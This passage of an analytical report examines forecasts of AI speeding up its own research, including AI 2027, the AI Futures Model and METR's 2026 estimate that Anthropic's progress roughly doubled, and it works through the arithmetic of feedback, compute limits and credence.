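The forecast fits 118 years of human research into about thirteen months. If the speed-up had stayed fivefold, the same work would have taken almost 24 years, so the result depends on each new system making research much faster than the last one did.

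Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the initial fivefold speed-up in some detail. They thought a superhuman coder would make programming about a hundred times faster. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next, so research as a whole would speed up far less. The larger figures depend more on surveys and intuition.

The human-only estimates are even less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years for the step to a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2.4 years to a million years for the next step. Their range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

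*AI 2027* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than most of the team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, although 2027 remained his most likely year. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the article suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's own forecasters did.

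The speed-up in research before full automation initially looked weaker than *AI 2027* predicted. A grading by the AI Futures Project, discussed on the blog Second Thoughts, found that AI's help to researchers had reached only 17% of the level predicted for that time. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction were closer to the predictions, and company revenue was at 80% of its predicted level and later exceeded it. A model can therefore predict investment and test scores fairly well while misjudging how much AI speeds up AI research.

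### When task lengths grow faster than exponentially

The forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive drew heavy criticism for a different assumption. It extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, even if AI never speeds up research.

Suppose AI can currently complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the next doubling of task length takes five months. The table compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10% at each doubling, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

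| Task length needed | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Ten years | 6.0 years | 3.2 years |
| A thousand years | 8.7 years | 3.7 years |

With shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.2 years, so the required task length hardly affects the result. A forecaster can be wrong about the requirement by a factor of a hundred and get nearly the same date. But this is little reassurance, because a few years of data don't clearly distinguish the curve from an ordinary exponential that has recently sped up.

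There is a reasonable argument that doubling times will shrink somewhat. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. And if AI eventually matches people at tasks of any length, its time horizon relative to theirs must become infinite at some finite level of ability. This supports an upward bend in the trend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

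Superexponential growth in time horizons is also easy to confuse with research feedback. Feedback makes AI improve faster, whereas the assumption of superexponential growth is that a given improvement adds more to the length of the tasks AI can do. A model that includes both can produce an early date mainly because of the superexponential assumption, so an early date isn't by itself evidence of strong feedback.

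### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model. It uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, then simulates how quickly companies will reach that level while automation speeds up their research. It also tracks AI's research taste after that point.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model projects full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it projects smaller AI speed-ups to research before that point. This revision shows how much the early speed-ups matter, since the speed-ups that come after full coding automation in *AI 2027* could not affect its date.

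Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including results for new models and METR's revised time-horizon measure. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

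Kokotajlo also came to think that an Automated Coder would have to handle one-year tasks with 80% reliability, rather than three-year tasks, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant at four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The listed reasons did not include a stronger estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

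By August, the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what task length corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

The group added company revenue and coding uplift as alternative measures. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group subtracts one from it, so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolates the growth of the result. For example, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 0.5, which then doubles to 1, 2 and 4, corresponding to uplifts of 2, 3 and 5. The new measures made the group's forecast dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expects faster AI progress than the group's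 other forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029.

### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group's dates moved much further, mainly because of a METR report. The report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.72, which brings the pace to about 1.7.

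Making every employee 1.7 times more productive would speed up AI progress by much less than 1.7 times. Suppose half of AI progress normally comes from growth in computing power and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If labour and computing power have equal weight in software research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, that requires 5.8 times as much labour.

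Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August version of the AI Futures Model gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 in November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group also used its model to reproduce the broad trend of *AI 2027*. In that reconstruction, the acceleration reached 1.7 around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimates imply.

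Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when the SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain inputs |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
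| Extend the growth in AI's research help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027, depending on how much help AI gave a year earlier |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7 acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Everyone who wrote the update now thinks the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's blog post on the reactions to METR's report, quotes Lifland as saying that his median was previously around 2030. The group members' estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

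Most of the 2027 dates don't require any further acceleration. The research-taste method continues the recent pace, which already includes AI's help. If that pace takes ten months to reach the SAR, in September 2027, removing the 1.7-fold acceleration from AI would lengthen the wait to seventeen months, until April 2028. Further automation could bring the SAR forward, which partly explains why the filtered AI Futures Model gives February 2027. That model also usually assumes that AI's research taste was already higher in September 2026.

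The February date is the least secure because it comes from a small minority of simulations. When something happens that a model considered very unlikely, the simulations that match it may describe the future well, or the model may be wrong in a way that none of them captures. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such a flaw, and that a 1.7 acceleration was 30% likely if it did and 4% likely if the model was sound. After seeing the acceleration, the forecaster should put the chance of the flaw at about 45%.

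The filtered simulations also give a later date if they have to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well, because that implies slower growth than most of them show.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake in its inputs and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is the model's treatment of coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder. This would fit the model's history, because in December 2025 the group reduced its estimate of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, and METR's estimates suggest that the reduction went too far.

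Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, strongly shortened his timelines because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He only moderately increased his credence that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, since a shortage of computing power could slow it later. Zvi put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argued that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when AI companies described their own progress.

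In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the capability estimates behind such forecasts. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected.

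If Naam is right, the SAR could be much further away than the extrapolations suggest, even if METR has measured the current pace correctly. A year of fast progress on well-defined tasks may bring AI only a small part of the way to good research judgement. This objection is stronger against the methods that extend benchmark trends than against the method based on staff reports, which gives the latest date in the table.

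### Models with long timelines

A forecaster can expect AI to speed up AI research a good deal and still expect AGI to take decades. If forty years of progress remain at today's pace, a speed-up that rises from 1 to 5 times that pace reduces the wait to twenty years. The same speed-up reduces a ten-year wait to five, so the fifteen-year gap between the two forecasts comes entirely from how much progress they assume remains.

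Ege Erdil, who led the study of idea production that found an r below 1 for computer chess, has argued for timelines of several decades. He thinks current systems lack many abilities that full automation requires, and that acquiring them will take much more computing power. He also doubts that a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. His timeline is long both because he thinks AI has further to go and because he expects it to speed up its own development less. Someone who rejected only the second view would still arrive at a date well after 2027.

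Another argument for long timelines is that the computing power used for AI can't keep growing so quickly. Companies have increased it partly by spending a larger share of their money and of the world's chips on AI, and neither share can rise forever. Davidson's simple calculation included this slowdown. How much it delays transformative AI depends on how much AI speeds up research in the meantime.

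Suppose ten years of progress remain, and after two years, slower growth in computing power halves the pace research would have without AI's help.

| | No feedback | Speed-up rises from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided pace stays constant | 10 years | 5.0 years |
| Unaided pace halves after two years | 18 years | 7.9 years |

The slowdown adds eight years without feedback but only three with it, because with feedback more of the work is finished before computing power becomes scarce. Feedback removes five years if the unaided pace stays constant and ten if it halves. If a sceptic expects 18 years and an optimist expects five, there is therefore no single way to divide their thirteen-year disagreement between feedback and computing power. Feedback accounts for five years or ten, depending on which assumption they change first.

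The example also leaves out that a shortage of computing power might make AI labour less useful. If researchers have too few computers for experiments, the speed-up might stop at 2 instead of rising to 5, and the wait would be much closer to the sceptic's estimate. This is the most serious version of the argument because the same shortage would both slow ordinary progress and weaken the feedback.

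### How much of the difference comes from feedback

The comparisons within each group of models are more informative than comparisons between their headline dates.

| Forecasts compared | Difference | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff with and without AI automation | 7 years | Feedback |
| Biological anchors and Davidson's median for AGI | 10 years | Feedback, higher spending and more computing power for running AI |
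| AI 2027's model and the AI Futures Model, for full coding automation | 3–5 years | In significant part, less feedback before full automation |
| AI Futures Model with an accelerating time horizon and with a plain exponential | 5 years | How improvements in AI translate into longer tasks |
| Kokotajlo's Automated Coder medians of December 2025 and April 2026 | About 1.5 years | Faster benchmark progress and a lower requirement |
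| Research-taste forecast of November 2026 with and without AI's existing help | About 7 months | Feedback |

Feedback removes fewer years as a milestone gets closer, even if the feedback is getting stronger. It shortened a twelve-year takeoff by seven years, but it can shorten a seventeen-month wait by seventeen months at most. The estimate of current abilities therefore matters more than the assumption about future acceleration to someone who expects the SAR in only a year or two. If several decades of ordinary research remain, feedback could still change the date by ten years or more.

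## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The newest forecasts rely heavily on estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research. AI companies publish many figures on this, but they measure three different quantities: the share of the work that AI does, the gain in researchers' productivity, and the increase in the pace at which AI systems improve. Only the last directly affects when AI reaches a milestone, and it can be small even when AI does most of the work.

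### From AI's share of the work to the pace of progress

Suppose researchers at a company used to spend 40% of their time programming, and AI now writes 90% of the code. If this cuts their programming time by 90%, a week's work takes 64% of a week, and each researcher is about 1.6 times as productive. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people have to check the code.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of labour productivity, to about 1.25 times its earlier level. If half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, which carries on as before, then progress as a whole is only about 1.1 times as fast. On these assumptions, where p is the gain in researchers' productivity,

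speed-up of progress = ½ + ½ × √p

| Researchers' productivity | Pace of software improvement | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The weights are rough, but other people's estimates are similar. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. He also cited an Anthropic estimate that a fourfold gain would make progress less than twice as fast.

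### What Anthropic and its staff report

Anthropic has published the most figures of this kind. In June 2026 it said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

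Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the extra code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If AI takes more lines to do the same job, the true gain is lower.

Estimates from staff surveys are much larger. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them a median of two times as productive, and the average for the later Mythos Preview model was four times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put the figure at around twelve times.

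People may not know how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR study, software engineers greatly overestimated their own gains. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also considered the October figures very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

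It's also unclear what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, in which Anthropic's AI systems would be as useful to it as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without any AI, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought a gain that large very unlikely. According to Todd, Greenblatt put the real gain from Mythos at about 1.6-fold.

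The growth in the survey answers may be more informative than their level. If Greenblatt was right about Mythos, staff were exaggerating by a factor of 2.5. If they exaggerated by the same factor in October, their twelvefold gain was really 4.8-fold, which would make AI progress about 1.6 times as fast under the formula above. But the exaggeration may not have stayed constant, and people excited about a new model may exaggerate more.

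Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures AI's share of the work, so even a steep rise is weak evidence that research is speeding up. If Claude leads the quarter of projects that matter least, or those that people would have finished quickly anyway, the pace of progress will hardly change.

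Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. A company planning to sell shares benefits if investors believe its technology is improving itself. A review by an outside organisation with access to the company's data could therefore be very useful, even if it looked at the same numbers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

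METR published such an assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, measurements of software efficiency, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it thought too sensitive to share. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

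The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined this measurement with other evidence. Most of the project's staff believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

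METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's own earlier ones, which were at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to the technical documents for those released models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, and they scored higher than any public model.

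METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

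Most of the reasoning behind these conclusions is secret. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Seeing this evidence might not settle the matter, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Outsiders can examine the published growth rate most closely, but it is not the main basis for METR's confidence.

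### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

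Part of that policy concerns the same quantity METR was measuring. Anthropic committed to specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026, it said it had not reached this point. But it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

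In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's opinion that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

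Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had described the speed-up as less than a factor of 2, while METR got 1.97 from the company's private figures. Both statements can be true, so the disagreement was smaller than it sounds. The measurement is so uncertain that it makes little sense for a safety commitment to depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

Rodriguez also reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the line. Anthropic based this claim on the current pace of progress and on what it expects from its next models. The claim is some evidence that METR's conclusion was right, because crossing the line commits the company to costly precautions, but it is not decisive, because rapid progress also appeals to investors.

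### Did the pace really double?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks or left out certain models. Rodriguez says almost every version still came out near 2, so the lowest figures are outliers, not equally good alternatives.

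The choice of comparison is a larger problem. When METR included models from other companies, the acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4. Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly at first and then caught up. Suppose its models had been gaining 10 points a year while the best models from all companies gained 14. If Anthropic then gained 19 points in a year, it improved 1.9 times as fast as it had before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry had. The 1.9 figure would be the better measure of what changed inside Anthropic, while 1.4 would better reflect how far the frontier moved.

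Todd noticed the same difference when Mythos appeared. Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put the model on trend. He first suspected that the indices used different tests. A commenter explained that both used the same scores from Anthropic, which Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with the scores of OpenAI and Google models.

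METR suggested that the comparison with other companies might also be misleading because Anthropic's earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. If rivals' scores exaggerated their abilities, Anthropic was not as far behind as it seemed and had less catching up to do. But tuning could also weaken the case for acceleration, because if Anthropic began in 2025 and 2026 to train more heavily for the kinds of task in its index, its scores would have risen faster than its models' general usefulness. The published growth rate is consistent with both possibilities.

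Some of the increase may also be a one-off. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Toby Ord argues that a much larger training run usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, he found that Anthropic's progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's comparison with other companies gave the same number, but used a different adjustment. In the example above, applying Ord's argument would mean treating 5 of the 19 points as a jump that won't recur, which leaves 14.

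If a large training run explained everything, progress should have returned to its old pace in the models after Mythos. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but argues that the three internal models rule this out. Ord's own figure of 1.4 is also still an increase. The one-off jump is a good reason to doubt that the pace doubled, but a weaker reason to doubt that it rose at all.

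Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that wasn't redacted. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers can reasonably give this some weight, since METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate, but they can't check it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result using public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

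### An earlier acceleration

AI progress had already sped up before the period METR studied. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

They fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. To see which kind would have forecast best, they fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. A curve that fits every past point often does badly on this test because it has fitted noise.

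Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

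This acceleration could have happened without AI speeding up AI research. At about the same time, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models use more computing power per answer. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it might have missed a real change.

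Epoch AI's result affects how we should read METR's, because the baseline METR used for its overall judgement, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models. The field as a whole was already moving faster than before in that period, but Anthropic may have been an exception. METR acknowledges that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The arrival of reasoning models also shows that a new training method can speed up progress on many benchmarks at once without AI doing much of the research. Another such method could in principle explain part of the acceleration after October 2025.

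### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's 80% is the least certain of its main figures, because it requires knowing what would have happened without AI's help. Rodriguez says METR thought that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. This argument depends on METR having considered all the plausible causes, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning from the public version.

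The pace picked up around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to program alone for hours at a time, so the timing fits AI assistance fairly well. But METR attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes, which makes the timing weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger argument is that the fast pace continued as AI took on more of the work.

One researcher told METR in an interview that the company was finding very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This suggests that AI could speed up research without having good judgement, by making people's ideas easier to try out. Employees said that AI mainly assisted researchers and that fully autonomous work contributed less, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

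The effect of the 80% figure depends on the size of the total acceleration.

| Pace relative to the earlier period | Pace with AI's contribution alone, if AI causes 80% of the increase | Labour productivity gain this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 6.0 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 18 times |

The last column uses the formula from the start of the section. A true acceleration of 1.3 or 1.4 would fit fairly well with Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter of 2026. An acceleration of 1.9 would require AI to have made researchers about six times as productive by October, which is about half of what they reported. An acceleration of 3 would require a larger productivity gain than they reported, so it would have to involve other causes or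 a less severe shortage of computing power than the formula assumes.

METR's figure also surprised experts. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong. His earlier doubts about the Mythos survey may still have been correct, because that survey came out half a year before METR finished and the models improved a good deal in between.

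### Would the acceleration continue by itself?

A faster pace is not necessarily self-sustaining. In September 2026, before METR had finished, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's feedback was strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their condition for this uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

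The feedback loop has three links. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three links' elasticities exceeds 1.

Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1.2% more efficient (an r of 1.2), 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability adds 1.5% to research effort. The product is 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is below 1, so progress would gradually slow down. If AI became more useful to researchers and the last figure rose to 1.8%, the product would be 1.08 and progress would accelerate. One low figure can keep the product below 1 even if the others are high.

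Cunningham and colleagues found that AI progress is self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated from reported gains among engineers that each point had raised it by only about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They concluded that progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the figure had been rising and might reach 15% soon.

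The 15% can be understood as how much more research each point takes than the last. If AI makes research only 9% more productive per point, each point takes about 5.5% longer than the one before, and after ten points progress would be about 40% slower. But staff and computing power have been growing too. If they add another 10% to research effort per point, the total increase is about 20%, more than the 15% needed, so progress speeds up. It would slow down again if the company stopped hiring and buying computers.

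METR's result is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, because Anthropic's pace could have doubled while much of the progress still came from outside inputs. Whether METR's figures imply a return above 15% also depends on how many points of capability produced the gain. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the leading models gained about 20 points in fourteen months. Anthropic's models may have gained at least as many in their year of faster progress.

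If AI makes the overall pace 1.7 times as fast, software research is going 2.4 times as fast, or about 4.5% faster per point over 20 points. The 5.8-fold gain in labour productivity alone works out to about 9% per point, which happens to match the original estimate. A rate of 15% per point would require the whole 2.4-fold gain to have come from about six points.

On this rough calculation, METR's finding makes it much more credible that AI's help is large, but doesn't raise the estimate above the threshold. The estimate could be far off. Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's scale exactly, and averaging over the year would obscure any recent increase. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further towards the end of that period.

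The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly software has been getting more efficient, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems for their own research. They ask AI companies to publish this, along with direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

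The two studies also share some staff and assumptions. Tom Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill both work at METR, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups. METR's work still adds to the earlier calculation. Cunningham and colleagues worried that shortages of computing power or data would weaken the feedback, but METR looked for such shortages inside a company and didn't find any likely to matter within a year.

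### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where AI may be improving faster than it is in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI's own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. For example, an AI system could keep getting better at making training code run faster, which would speed up the search for further improvements, while making ordinary progress at running a business or treating patients.

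This could happen because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. The line between the two kinds of capability isn't sharp. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so an acceleration in narrow capabilities would still have some economic effects, and some of the gains might eventually spread to messier work.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each gain in software efficiency improves them. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency adds 10 points to both narrow and broad capabilities. If later doublings still add 10 points to narrow capabilities but only 5, then 2, then 1 to broad ones, AI research can accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere levels off.

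Even the narrow acceleration might be short. AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, training overall becomes 1.8 times more efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same step adds only about 9%, because the other step now uses nearly all the computing power. Some steps also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

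Rapid progress at Anthropic could be such a spurt. METR did not find bottlenecks, which is evidence against a spurt that ends within a year. But METR has changed its mind on the subject more than once, which limits how much this finding should reassure or alarm anyone.

Naam's criticism is most relevant here. In a September 2026 post titled *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while its benchmark scores were rising quickly. Real tasks are closer than benchmarks to what determines the pace of research, so his evidence deserves attention even though it covers only one company over a short period. METR's evidence comes from a different company, Anthropic, which may have been getting more help from its models than OpenAI was.

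If both are right, AI may be speeding up research mainly by doing well-defined tasks, such as writing code and running many experiments, without getting much better at choosing what to study. That fits what Anthropic's employees told METR about AI as an assistant.

Test scores can also lag behind real ability. METR noted that growth in Anthropic's index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in AI's scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Models that already score highly on a benchmark can't score much higher, however much they improve.

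METR's figure is therefore most relevant to forecasts of the Automated Coder, which mainly requires the well-specified skills that the index measures. It is less informative about AGI, because forecasters must also judge how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. It is even less informative about transformative AI, because a company can double the pace of its research without its customers changing how they work.

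## How credence in rapid self-improvement should change a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI will rapidly improve itself can still give a date. She can make one forecast assuming that it will and another assuming that it won't, then average them according to how likely she thinks each assumption is. If c is her credence in rapid self-improvement,

chance of the milestone by a date = c × (chance with rapid self-improvement) + (1 − c) × (chance without it)

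Suppose she gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 with rapid self-improvement and a 30% chance without it.

| Credence | Calculation | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% | 55% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% | 75% |

Each ten-point increase in credence adds five points to the forecast, because the two conditional forecasts are fifty points apart. If they were only ten points apart, raising credence from 10% to 90% would move the forecast by just eight points. We therefore can't infer much about someone's timeline from their credence unless we also know both of their conditional forecasts.

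The effect on a forecast also depends on when self-improvement starts. Chalmers defends the argument for superintelligence but allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so his belief has little effect on a forecast for 2040. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will rapidly improve itself one day, but gives only a 50% chance that this starts early enough to matter by 2040. If the milestone has a 90% chance with an early start and a 30% chance without one, her forecast is 60%.

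Survey medians can't serve as a forecast that excludes self-improvement, because many respondents have already allowed for some. Adding its effect to the medians would count self-improvement twice.

### Which milestones are sensitive to it

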